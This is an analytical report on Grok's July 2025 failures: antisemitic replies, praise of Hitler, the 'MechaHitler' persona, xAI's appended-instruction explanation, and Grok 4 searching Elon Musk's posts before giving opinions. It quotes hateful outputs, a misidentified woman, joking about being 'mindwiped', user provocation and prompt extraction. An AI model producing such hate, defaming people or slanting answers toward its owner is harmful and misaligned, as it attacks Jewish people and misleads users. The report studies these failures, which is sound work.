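The antisemitic posts started with a provocation from an X account under the name Cindy Steinberg, which had celebrated the deaths of white children in the Texas floods and called them "future fascists". The Blaze, a conservative outlet, gives the account's handle as Rad_Reflections. Czopek describes it as a troll account, meaning that whoever ran it was probably writing to enrage people. The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025) later included part of the Steinberg post as one of "the posts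 in question", wrongly implying that Grok had written it.

A user then showed Grok a screenshot of a woman and asked who she was. Grok replied that she was Cindy Steinberg, tagged the account and said she was gleefully celebrating the deaths. It added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say."

Grok misidentified the woman in the picture. The Forward's *Calling itself ‘MechaHitler,’ Elon Musk’s AI tool spreads antisemitic conspiracies* traced the picture to a TikTok video about women in the military, and the name tag on her uniform showed a different name. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) found what appears to be the same video, posted on TikTok in 2021, four years before the floods. Grok had apparently been replying to the troll account in another thread, so it may have carried the name over from there. It accused an uninvolved woman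 of rejoicing over dead children in front of a very large audience.

"Every damn time" is an antisemitic meme. People post it when someone with a Jewish surname has done or said something objectionable, to suggest that Jews are always behind such things. It misleads by selection, since people don't post it when someone without a Jewish surname does the same. In this case, even the person cited, a Steinberg, was very likely invented.

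Several users asked Grok what it had meant. In a reply quoted by CBS News, Grok called the remark "a cheeky nod to the pattern-noticing meme" and claimed that people with surnames like Steinberg keep turning up in extreme left-wing activism, especially "the anti-white variety". It added that this was not the case every time, "but enough to raise eyebrows".

Grok made similar remarks well beyond that conversation. Marcus's *Elon Musk's Grok AI echoes antisemitic tropes after latest 'politically incorrect' update* describes how Grok, replying to various posts throughout Tuesday, linked people with Jewish-sounding names to hate, radicalism and deceit. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, an advocacy group, pointed out that Grok had used the phrase "every damn time" hundreds of times. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, the legislators say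 that Grok repeated a neo-Nazi trope, probably the same phrase, more than 100 times in one hour.

At the autumn rate of about 13,000 replies an hour, 100 replies would be less than 1% of the bot's hourly output, so most people who tagged Grok that day probably got an ordinary answer. A raw count of the phrase may also include replies in which Grok explained it to users who asked. Even so, hundreds of uses cannot all have come from one thread.

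### Hitler and "MechaHitler"

During these exchanges, a user asked Grok to pick the person from 20th-century history who could best tackle "this problem", meaning the supposed hatred of white people. Grok named Adolf Hitler, "no question", and wrote that he would "spot the pattern and handle it decisively". When another user asked why Hitler would be effective, Grok summarized the methods of the Holocaust, including round-ups, camps and the removal of rights, and recommended them because they were total. In a separate post, it wrote that Hitler would have "crushed it".

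On Wednesday morning The Forward asked Grok the same question. Grok suggested Nelson Mandela, with Martin Luther King Jr. and Rabbi Abraham Joshua Heschel as the other leading candidates. The contrast is striking, but this was not a clean before-and-after test, because the original question was about hatred of white people in particular and Grok took The Forward's question to be about racial hatred in general. xAI had also intervened by then.

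Grok also began to call itself "MechaHitler", a name from *Wolfenstein 3D*, a 1992 shooting game in which the player fights Hitler, who wears a suit of robotic armour. JNS's *After posting support for Adolf Hitler, Musk takes Grok AI offline* quotes a typical post: "Embracing my inner MechaHitler is the only way." The post went on to favour "uncensored truth bombs" over "woke lobotomies" and ended, "If that saves the world, count me in." It reads like a reply to someone who had proposed the name, but JNS doesn't quote the user's post, so it is unclear who used the name first. PinkNews' *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025) reports further posts under the name, including praise of the "white man" for his innovation and grit. Grok later called the whole thing "pure satire".

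In some replies, Grok played a rebel whose makers were about to silence it. The Post Millennial quotes it joking that if Musk "mindwipes me tonight, at least I'll die based". When a user asked what had happened to it, Grok replied that nothing had, and that "Elon's recent tweaks just dialed down the woke filters". News reports repeated this line widely. Grok had access to the news and could have based the line on coverage since Friday, so it is not necessarily a confession, although it sounds like one.

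### What users asked for and what they did not

AF Post, an account on X, announced that Grok was praising Hitler and naming Jews "unprompted", which was half right. Grok chose Hitler itself, but a user had asked it for a historical figure in terms that called for somebody ruthless. The request about the screenshot was only for a name. Grok added the comment on the surname uninvited, which makes that comment more telling than the choice of Hitler.

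In other cases users supplied the Nazi material themselves. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* cites NBC News reporting that Grok replied approvingly to antisemitic memes and Hitler emojis. By then people were tagging Grok to see how far it would go, and they shared the worst results. These replies are still failures, because a public chatbot should be able to decline such bait, but they reveal less about what Grok would write for a user who wanted an ordinary answer.

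Users prompted Grok to write detailed fantasies of breaking into the home of Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer and liberal commentator, and raping him. Grok posted them publicly under its own name. Stancil said he was considering a lawsuit against X. Other users obtained sexually explicit comments about Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive. She resigned the next day without giving a reason, and no public evidence connects her decision to the posts.

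Grok also posted abuse in Polish and Turkish. In Polish it wrote obscene attacks on the prime minister, Donald Tusk, calling him a traitor and making sexual remarks about him and his wife. It repeated accusations common on the Polish right, but also criticised the main right-wing party, Law and Justice, and its leader, Jarosław Kaczyński. It attacked Pope John Paul II as well. In Turkish it insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Authorities in both countries soon took action.

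A simple shift to the right does not fully explain these posts. It fits the abuse of a centrist Polish prime minister much better than the abuse of Kaczyński and Erdoğan. A tendency to insult whoever came up would explain more of the posts, but not the remarks about surnames, which repeatedly singled out Jews.

### The shutdown

xAI stopped the bot's text replies at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time on Tuesday. The company had noticed the problem that morning, so the bot had kept posting for more than three hours while staff investigated. For a while afterwards it answered users only with images.

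Czopek reports that at about 3 p.m. Pacific, Grok called its earlier posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration" and condemned Nazism and Hitler unequivocally. Grok 4 came out the next day, however, so no newer model had yet taken over. Czopek places a second statement from the account at about 4 p.m., after the text replies had stopped. PinkNews attributes this one to xAI. It said that the company was working to remove the "inappropriate posts" and had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests an automatic filter on replies before publication.

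xAI also took the line about politically incorrect claims out of the published prompt that Tuesday. It deleted many of the posts, though The Decoder found some still online. When The Forward's reporter asked Grok's private chat service why the account had made the antisemitic claims, it repeatedly answered that it could not analyse the post because critical content was "deleted or protected".

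## What caused the July posts: xAI's account tested

xAI published its explanation on the Grok account during the night of 11 to 12 July, three days after it had stopped the bot. Most posts on that account are the model's output, but according to *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025), these appear to be an official statement by the company. They are far more detailed than anything xAI had said in May.

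### The statement of 12 July

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces most of xAI's apology. xAI said that an update to "an upstream code path" went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July. Upstream code runs before the model, and for a reply bot it includes the software that assembles the text the model will read. The update brought back deprecated code, which developers have retired but not yet deleted. This code added an old set of instructions to the bot's context. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

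A fault like this is hard to spot in advance. Someone checking the prompt file would have found nothing wrong, because the software added the extra text only when it assembled the context. xAI usually runs tests before it connects a new model to the bot, but this update involved no new model, and xAI did not say whether anyone had tested the update.

xAI published the appended instructions, which do not mention Jews, race or Hitler. They described Grok as a "maximally based and truth seeking AI" that was extremely sceptical and did not blindly defer to mainstream authority or the media. They told it to mention any news or backstory related to a post, and not to state the obvious, include links or make promises to users. They also told it to admit when it was guessing, but it did not do so when it named the woman in the screenshot "Cindy Steinberg".

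The text is plausible as an old xAI prompt because its sentence about scepticism matches the bot's published instructions from May. Grok also used similar wording in a reply quoted in thezvi's newsletter article *No, Grok, No*, where it explained the appeal of being MechaHitler and called itself "engineered for maximum based output". The article appeared on 9 July, before xAI had revealed the words "maximally based". The similarity is only suggestive, because "based" is common slang on X.

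xAI's staff looked for the harmful lines by ablation, which means removing one part of a system at a time to see which part causes an effect. They blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) quotes. One told Grok that it tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The remaining one told Grok to reply "just like a human", to keep the reply engaging and not to repeat what the post already said.

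According to xAI, these lines together led Grok to ignore its "core values" in some cases to give an engaging answer, and to reinforce any leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. xAI said the instruction about tone in particular led Grok to prioritize fitting in with earlier posts over answering responsibly or refusing.

The instructions were active for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot, citing "increased abusive usage". Staff then deleted the instructions, restructured the system and ran simulations of the threads that had set off the bad replies. xAI also said it had added monitoring and new pre-release checks.

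### How hostility builds up in a thread

The Steinberg replies show how an instruction about tone could lead Grok to write something hateful, even though the instruction didn't mention hatred. The conversation started from the troll account's post about the floods, and a user asked only who the woman in a screenshot was. But the appended instructions also required Grok to bring in related news, match the tone of the thread, which was angry, and add something engaging that wasn't already in the post. Grok's answer, which the AI news site Maginative reprints, did all of this. It named the woman, brought in the Texas floods, condemned her furiously and remarked on her surname. xAI did not list the instruction about related news among those it blamed, although the answer follows it closely.

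Once Grok had posted this, the reply could become part of the context for the next one. When users asked what the remark meant, the model had to continue a conversation in which it had apparently already made an antisemitic insinuation. In the explanation quoted by CBS News, it referred to "pattern-noticing". Another user then asked which historical figure could deal with "this problem", and Grok picked Hitler, saying he would "spot the pattern" and handle it "every damn time". Both phrases come from Grok's earlier replies. Without the deleted threads, nobody outside the company can confirm that those replies were in the model's context, but one would expect this repetition if they were.

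Criticism could also contribute to such posts. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* quotes a reply in which Grok wrote that if calling out radicals made it "literally Hitler", then "pass the mustache". Grok seems to have adopted its critics' accusation as a role.

Mirroring alone would only keep a thread as hostile as it already was. Suppose hostility had a score, and each reply scored g times as high as the text it answered. After five rounds, the score would fall to about a third of its starting value if g were 0.8, but rise to about two and a half times its starting value if g were 1.2. The numbers are invented, but they show why a modest change in instructions could have a large effect in a long thread and hardly any in a short one.

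The other two lines that xAI blamed would both tend to raise g. A reply that cannot repeat the post has to add something, and if it must also match an angry tone and is allowed to offend, it will often add another insult. Users raised g further by answering and sharing the worst replies.

This would also explain why most people who tagged Grok that day probably saw nothing unusual. Most requests concern ordinary threads, where matching the tone does little harm.

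The loop explains the escalation better than it explains why Grok targeted Jews. Nobody is known to have mentioned Jews before Grok commented on the surname, so the meme must have come from the model's training or from other posts in its context. An instruction to sound human and "based" may have made Grok more likely to repeat it, since models learn opinions together with the style people usually express them in.

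### What the ablations can establish

xAI published no data from its ablations. It did not say how many threads it had tested, how many replies it had generated for each version of the instructions or what it had counted as an undesired response. Nor did it say whether removing a single line was enough to stop the bad replies or whether all three had to go.

These gaps matter because an ablation shows only the effect of removing a part while everything else stays in place. Suppose the antisemitic replies required both the appended line about tone and the line about "politically incorrect" claims in the bot's published prompt. Removing either would then have stopped them, but a team that tested only the appended lines would have identified only the tone line as a cause. If instead either of two lines is enough to produce the behaviour, removing one changes nothing, so testing them one at a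 time misses both.

For the same reason, an experiment that varies only the instructions cannot rule out the model as a cause. It can show that Grok 3 behaved badly with the three lines and acceptably without them, but not whether a differently trained model would have behaved acceptably with them.

Outsiders also cannot learn much about the cause from the bot's return to normal, because by then xAI had made several changes, any of which could have helped. It had deleted the appended instructions, taken a line out of the published prompt, announced a filter for hate speech, restructured the software and released Grok 4.

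The line about offending the politically correct raises another doubt about xAI's account. Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. That history only starts in May 2025, so an older, retired instruction could well be missing from it, but that leaves xAI's word as the only evidence of where the line came from.

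### Posts from before the update

The update cannot have caused the replies about Jewish executives in Hollywood, because they came at least a day before it. *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’* (Ha, 2025) reported them on Sunday 6 July. *Did You Try ‘Improved’ Grok?* (Amin, 2025) covered them on Monday at 8:26 a.m. Indian time, which was still Sunday evening in California.

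| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 or 6 July | Grok writes about Jewish executives in Hollywood |
| 6 July, 4:01 p.m. | xAI publishes the "politically incorrect" line |
| 6 July, 7:56 p.m. | Amin's article appears |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | The update appends the old instructions |
| 8 July, 7:53 a.m. | Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a rightward tilt |
| 8 July, about 3:13 p.m. | xAI stops the bot |
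| 8 July, late in the day | xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line |

Grok's answer against electing Democrats and its reply in Musk's voice also came too early to fall within the 16 hours in xAI's account. MobileSyrup includes a user's post from 6 July with a screenshot of the reply in Musk's voice. News reports date the Steinberg remarks and the praise of Hitler to Tuesday 8 July, which fits the 16 hours.

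When Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote about Grok's conservative answers that morning, the appended instructions had been active for nearly nine hours. The article mentions neither Hitler nor the surname remarks. The reporter may not have seen such posts, but the omission is also consistent with the instructions doing limited harm until Grok replied in a sufficiently hostile thread.

xAI's explanation is therefore probably right about why Grok became so much worse on 8 July, but something else must have caused the weekend's posts, and the statement does not address them.

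One possible cause is a larger revision of the published prompt. In a comment that thezvi reproduces, Wyatt Walls, who had found the February instruction, pointed out that xAI had removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and web search results. He dated the change to two days before the shutdown. Without that warning, Grok might treat whatever it found as established fact. The Hollywood replies fit this explanation, since Grok repeated what "critics" alleged and called it substantiated. Timing is again a problem, because the replies seem to predate the published revision, though xAI could have been using the new text before publishing it.

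The selection of sources may also have changed. After Grok warned against electing Democrats, citing the Heritage Foundation, a user quoted by thezvi said the published prompts had not changed and suspected the software that retrieves material for the model. As thezvi observed, an answer built on one or two sources depends heavily on who or what picks them, and the selection here could have been the result of deliberate steering or an unreliable search. Retraining before Musk's 4 July announcement would also fit the timing.

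### The "politically incorrect" line

Before xAI's statement, people mainly suspected the published instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”* reports that Aaron Reichlin-Melnick, who had noticed that the instruction was removed, thought it might be the cause. An article on CBS News said that this instruction and the one to assume media bias were likely key factors.

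The published line explains the conservative answers better than it explains the praise of Hitler. It had been public for 31 hours when the update went live, and the bot may have been using it for longer. If the line were enough to cause the worst posts, they should have started on Sunday or Monday. Its removal is weak evidence about the cause, because xAI stopped the bot's text replies at around the same time.

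Tests by the New York Times suggest the same. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, Grok's answer to the newspaper after the 6 July change was that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the newspaper's test questions, mostly those about government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. Musk had asked for this kind of political shift, which was far less extreme than recommending the Holocaust.

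xAI had removed the line from the prompt for Grok 3, the model behind its reply bot. The line soon reappeared, but in the prompt for Grok 4, which apparently serves the app and the website. xAI keeps separate prompts for the reply bot and the chat assistant, though reports often don't distinguish them. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) shows that the line was in the Grok 4 prompt by 11 July, and MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports it in the published Grok 4 prompt after xAI's changes of 15 July. Willison's (2025) post about those changes names a separate Grok 4 file.

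xAI probably put a stricter version back into the bot's instructions too. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes revised prompts that required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims" for anything politically incorrect and told Grok to assume that X users, not only the media, were biased. The article does not say which file was revised. But xAI had just promised to publish the bot's new prompt, and the revision also covered users who try to provoke Grok, a bigger problem in public threads than in private chats.

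No comparable wave of antisemitic posts followed in July, further evidence that the line was not enough by itself. This evidence is limited because the model and the surrounding instructions had also changed. The line could still have contributed on 8 July, when Grok's public instructions permitted it to be politically incorrect and the appended ones encouraged it to offend politically correct people.

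### Musk's explanations and the part users played

On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. PC Gamer reports that he later blamed a "system prompt regression" that let people manipulate Grok. In a regression, an update breaks something that used to work, often by bringing back old code. Musk's description therefore agrees with xAI's later statement, although he put more of the blame on users.

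Users did provoke Grok. thezvi discusses an exchange in which Grok seems to have been given a choice between "MechaHitler" and "Gigajew", so in that case a user had probably supplied the name. He thought other chatbots would not have fallen for the trick. He also warned that messages to Grok can contain instructions that the model reads but that do not show in a screenshot. Hidden instructions may therefore have contributed to some of the most notorious replies.

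But a model that was too obedient would have answered the question about the screenshot with only a name. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University who used to work at Twitter, said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that manipulation was a real problem but did not fully explain the posts. If one instruction was all that kept Grok from Nazi rhetoric, he said, that was like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. He thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a line in the prompt.

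Messing spoke before xAI revealed the appended instructions, and he was judging the milder public line. The fault seems to have been confined to the reply bot, which is stronger evidence against a change in training. xAI said no other Grok service had the problem, and thezvi knew of no reports of it in the private version. Retraining the shared model should have affected both the bot and the private version, unless the bot ran its own version of the model.

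On 12 July, the date of xAI's statement, Musk himself described a problem with the underlying model. He wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a feebly progressive chatbot and "mechahitler". He said he had spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". A foundation model is the network produced by the first, largest round of training. The next day he complained that the internet held a great deal of left-wing nonsense, much less right-wing nonsense and little in between.

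This is hard to reconcile with xAI's claim that the cause was independent of the model. Both can be true only if xAI meant that the update had not altered the model, which is true but leaves open how much the model contributed. It is also odd that Musk spent several hours on the problem, since there should have been little left to solve if deleting the appended instructions had cured the fault. He may have been talking about the wider difficulty of giving Grok the politics he wanted. Ha recalls that Musk had already complained before the July posts that Grok's training contained "far too much garbage".

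A model following instructions can only draw on what it has learned. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, told the site that xAI had trained Grok partly on X posts and that chatbots are extremely sensitive to changes in their instructions. The training data can explain why Grok made the same kind of remarks as antisemites on X, and the appended instructions can explain why those remarks surged on one particular day.

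### Outside tests

Nobody outside xAI seems to have published a direct reproduction of the July behaviour using the appended instructions. The closest experiments each test part of xAI's explanation.

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested whether changing only the system prompt measurably changes a model's answers. They used Grok 4's prompt in 50 pairs of test runs, altering it between the two runs in 37 pairs and leaving it unchanged in 13. In every run they asked the model general questions about political, social and religious matters several times. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged the lists for each run and calculated how similar the two averages were. They then shuffled answers between the runs to estimate how often a difference that large would occur by chance. The method correctly identified whether the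 prompt had changed in all 50 pairs. Editing the prompt can therefore change Grok's answers on sensitive subjects without any retraining, but the test detects only that answers differ, not whether they became more hateful.

The feedback loop resembles the method of *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023), in which researchers repeatedly gave models toxic text and asked for something worse. They obtained antisemitic and racist output from nine models. In a comparison of eight models, only Google's PaLM 2 used the Nazi term "Untermensch" (subhuman) in its toxic output, although at least two of the others could use the word in a sentence when asked. The same treatment produced different material from different models, which suggests that Grok's training may have mattered too. The analogy is loose, however, because the researchers explicitly asked for escalation and xAI's instructions did not.

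Grok also mirrored its users outside the 16 hours, so the appended instruction at most strengthened an existing tendency. Migliarini and colleagues screened Grok's replies from March to October 2025 with an automatic classifier, then read the 366 it flagged, about 0.09% of the total. Most of the offensive replies came after users asked Grok to play a character or were hostile themselves. One user asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water and then swore at Grok, which explained the physics correctly in equally foul language.

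The researchers' collection can't show what happened on 8 July. The classifier found no identity attacks in seven months, so evidently the collection missed the antisemitic replies or the classifier failed to recognise them. X may have deleted many of the replies before the researchers could collect them. The researchers had also reduced their sampling in July to about 150 conversations every six hours, which would give only about 400 for the whole period of the fault.

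A direct test would start with reconstructed threads like the Steinberg one and the version of Grok 3 the bot was using. Researchers would generate several hundred replies with the published prompt alone, with the appended instructions added, and with the suspect lines removed one at a time and in combination. Repeating the test on other companies' models would show how much depended on Grok's training. Only xAI could run the test with the original model, the complete threads and that day's search results, so an outsider's failure to reproduce the posts would be much weaker evidence than a success.

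## 9 to 15 July 2025: Grok 4 looks up Elon Musk's opinions

xAI presented Grok 4 in a livestream late on Wednesday 9 July, a day after it had stopped the reply bot for praising Hitler. Musk said he wanted to create a maximally truth-seeking AI. By Thursday, subscribers were noticing that when they asked the new model for its opinion on a divisive subject, it sometimes searched X to find out what Musk thought. This happened in the Grok app and on the website, where conversations are private, but users could catch it because Grok 4 shows them what it searches for.

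### A model that chooses its own searches

Grok 4 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long working text before it answers. xAI trained it to do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training software adjusts it to make whatever led to good scores more likely. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes using the same method to teach the model to use tools, including a code interpreter, a web browser and search functions for X. Grok 3 had no such training, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*.

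Grok 4 decides whether to search, writes the query, reads the results and may then search again. In xAI's demonstration, a user vaguely remembers a popular post about a word puzzle involving legs. Grok runs a series of queries, limiting some to certain dates or to posts with at least 100 or 500 likes, until it finds a likely match. The search syntax can also limit a query to one account's posts.

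The app displays the steps as short headings and bullet points, with the searches in between. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4* that users can't see the reasoning text or turn the reasoning off. The bullet points are therefore weaker evidence than the searches, whose queries and results record something the system did. A line about why Grok consulted Musk summarises text that outsiders can't read, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its behaviour.

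### One word on Israel and Palestine

In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes buying a month's subscription and asking Grok 4, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." He admits this was a gotcha question, since a one-word answer can't set out both sides.

Grok looked up Musk on the first attempt. According to the summary, it began by noting that it had no personal opinions but was built to seek truth, and that a search might help with a controversial topic. It searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)", which returns only Musk's own posts. In the summary, Grok also mentioned his influence and said it was looking at his views "to see if they guide the answer". The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

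Willison had heard about the behaviour from Jeremy Howard, a data scientist. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* credits Howard with documenting it first, although Willison traced it back through Howard to other users. Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations Grok gave for a question about Israel and Palestine concerned Musk's views. According to HyperAI's *Grok Responds to Israel-Palestine Conflict, Cites 54 Elon Musk Views*, the recording shows Grok looking through Musk's posts, then searching the web for more of his opinions, and adding other people's views only at the end. The count covers a single question and measures what Grok retrieved, which may differ from what influenced the answer. CNBC's *Grok 4 appears to seek Elon Musk’s views when answering controversial questions* (2025) confirmed the behaviour with almost the same question, which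 asked for a one-word answer.

Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* reports that Grok also searched for Musk's views when TechCrunch asked for its stance on abortion and on US immigration. The immigration answer included a section on Grok's alignment with Musk's views. Grok did not consult Musk's posts when TechCrunch asked about innocuous topics, such as the best type of mango, an example given by The Decoder. The Decoder also lists the First Amendment among the subjects on which Grok looked up Musk's views.

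When Grok couldn't find Musk's opinion on a question, it sometimes guessed what he would think. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* describes its response when asked whom it supported for mayor of New York. Grok studied the polls, looked at Musk's posts and noted that his latest messages didn't mention the election. It then discussed the proposals of the Democratic candidate, Zohran Mamdani, and warned that measures such as a $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision".

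### How often it happened

In AFP's tests, Grok referred to Musk only for certain questions and in most cases didn't cite him. Grok did not always look up Musk's views even when asked for a one-word answer on Israel and Palestine. Willison reproduces a screenshot from a user called wasted_alpha in which Grok searched X for posts by the Grok account, found nothing recent on the conflict and searched the web for "Grok AI stance on Israel Palestine conflict". It then answered "Palestine".

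wasted_alpha also noticed that the wording of the question made a difference. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ignored the request for one word. It ran three web searches and two searches on X, then wrote a long answer with a table of arguments on each side. heise online's *Controversial topics* likewise associates the behaviour with questions that ask Grok for its own opinion by addressing it as "you".

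Nobody published figures on how often Grok 4 searched for Musk's views. For the question that asked for a one-word answer, Willison had only his own run, two similar results from other people and one exception. Users were also more likely to share a search for Musk's posts than an uneventful answer. Several people independently produced the behaviour within two days, often at the first try, but their reports aren't enough to determine whether it affected a tenth of opinion questions or most of them.

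The effect of Musk's posts on Grok's answers is even harder to judge. Grok answered "Israel" after reading his posts and "Palestine" after looking for its own past statements, but two runs could differ by chance. To measure the effect, a tester would have to ask each question many times with Musk's posts available and many times with them blocked, then compare the answers.

### The visible instructions

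The system prompt was an obvious possible cause, because xAI had blamed changes to it for the South Africa replies in May. Willison asked Grok for its prompt and posted the text it gave him on GitHub (simonw, 2025). The text does not mention Musk. In it, xAI told Grok to "search for a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders" when a controversial question required a search, much as it had in the reply bot's prompt of 6 July.

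xAI also encouraged Grok to make deep and wide searches of X for the activity of "specific users/entities". This instruction may have made a search of one person's posts more likely, but it doesn't explain why the person was Musk. A commenter in *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion on controversial questions* wondered whether Grok was reading the word "stakeholders" ambiguously. Musk certainly has a stake in xAI, but Grok would have had to read the word that way for "who do you support" and differently for "who should one support".

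Some other instruction could have remained hidden. Another GitHub user commented that Willison's copy lacked the description of Grok's tools. Willison asked Grok separately for the instructions for its search tool, and these didn't mention Musk either. *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views* points out that a chatbot's context can also include "memories" from a user's earlier conversations. But several people saw the same behaviour, and they are unlikely to have all had similar memories stored.

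Willison thought a secret instruction was unlikely because Grok readily repeated its prompt, and because xAI had told it not to mention the guidelines "unless the user explicitly asks for them". That is reasonable but not conclusive, since a copy obtained from a model can be incomplete. Willison soon passed on a user's report that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, would not reveal its prompt. When AFP asked whether its programming included instructions to consult Musk, Grok denied it, but this denial is weak evidence, as were its admissions in May.

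The effect of the pronoun is better evidence against a hidden order. If xAI had told Grok to follow Musk on controversial subjects, Grok should also have done so when asked "who should one support". An order limited to questions about Grok's own opinion would explain the difference, but it would be an oddly narrow way to spread Musk's views.

### Training and inference

In The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, Tim Kellogg, an AI architect at the software company Icertis, said that changes to system prompts had caused such oddities in the past, but that this one seemed "baked into the core of Grok", though he couldn't say how. Reinforcement learning could have caused it. If the people or software scoring Grok's practice answers preferred those that agreed with Musk, the model could have learned to look up his opinion to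 score well. There is no public evidence that xAI scored answers this way. There is also little evidence against it, because the company released Grok 4 without a system card, the document in which developers usually describe how they trained and tested a model.

Willison's best guess, which doesn't depend on such scoring, is that when a user asks Grok for an opinion it doesn't have, it looks for Musk's. The prompt begins by stating that the model is Grok 4 and that xAI built it, and the model learned in training that Musk owns xAI. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois quoted in the same news report as Kellogg, thought it most plausible that Grok was interpreting "Who do you support?" as a question about xAI's leadership. In both explanations, Grok responds to the word "you" by looking for someone whose opinion could count as its own. The run in which Grok searched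 for its earlier statements fits Willison's explanation particularly well.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that gave other models true or false information about which model they were. The models strongly preferred the company that matched the identity they had been given, even when that identity was false. The same pattern appeared for chief executives, although it was mixed with a general preference for the better-known ones. A model can therefore favour a company because its context says the company made it, without training to favour that company in particular. However, preferring a chief executive is quite different from searching for his posts before answering a question about Gaza.

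However, knowing which company built it doesn't make every model favour that company. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 differently worded requests. Other models graded how favourable the answers were. Finke and Casper then estimated how much more favourably each company's models discussed stories about their own maker, adjusting for differences in how favourable the models were overall and how damaging the stories were. A score of 1 would mean that a model always defended its maker and always condemned the other companies.

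xAI's three models had the highest score, 0.148, compared with 0.082 for DeepSeek's, 0.047 for Anthropic's and 0.036 for OpenAI's. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no such partiality. If knowing its maker were enough to make a model partial, all seven companies should have had the problem. The companies' training, or their models' awareness of who made them, must differ in some relevant way. Finke and Casper couldn't tell whether the partial companies had intended the effect, produced it by accident or trained models that protect a maker's reputation as a goal of their own. They also tested models from 2026, so their results are only indirect evidence about Grok 4.

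Inference and training are compatible explanations. Grok could infer that Musk's opinion should guide its answer only if it assumed that a chatbot should agree with its owner, and that assumption most likely came from training. Training could have produced it without anyone rewarding agreement with Musk. His complaints about Grok's answers and promises to fix them were all over the internet, and a model trained on such text could easily learn to treat its owner's opinion as decisive.

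### A surname from a search

On Sunday 13 July, the X user Riley Goodside asked Grok 4 Heavy to return its surname and no other text. It answered "Hitler", as TechIssuesToday reported, and several other users posted the same result. PupuWeb reported that some users of the ordinary Grok 4 also got "Hitler", while others got "smith", "4" or "none", and that Grok gave its first name as "Adolf".

Grok has no surname, and the request did not allow it to explain that in a sentence. According to xAI, the model searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had deleted many of the reply bot's posts under that name, but screenshots and news reports remained online, so a search for Grok's name five days after the posts would naturally turn up "MechaHitler".

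The bot was running on Grok 3, not Grok 4, when it wrote those posts. The two models were different networks that shared a brand name. Grok 4 had no memory to check the reports against, and its prompt identified it only as Grok 4, built by xAI. Pages describing what "Grok" had done therefore looked to it like information about itself.

The lookups of Musk's views seem to have worked in much the same way. When asked for its opinion, Grok sometimes searched for its owner's statements and sometimes for its own past statements. When asked for its name, it searched for what people called it. Willison suspected that the model had "a weird sense of identity". In each case it answered a question about itself by relying on what it found on the internet. If a chatbot works this way, a brief episode of bad behavior can become a lasting trait, because each new answer adds to the material that later searches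 will find. Anyone can also try to change how it describes itself by publishing enough pages about it.

### xAI's explanation and repair

xAI acknowledged the problem in stages. On 13 July, The Decoder found a developers' comment in Grok's updated prompt about subjective questions. It explained that forming preferences from the public statements of Grok's developers, Musk in particular, was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

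On 15 July xAI published a statement on both faults, which Willison (2025) reproduces. The company said that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and that because it knew it was Grok 4 by xAI, it then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said, "to align itself with the company".

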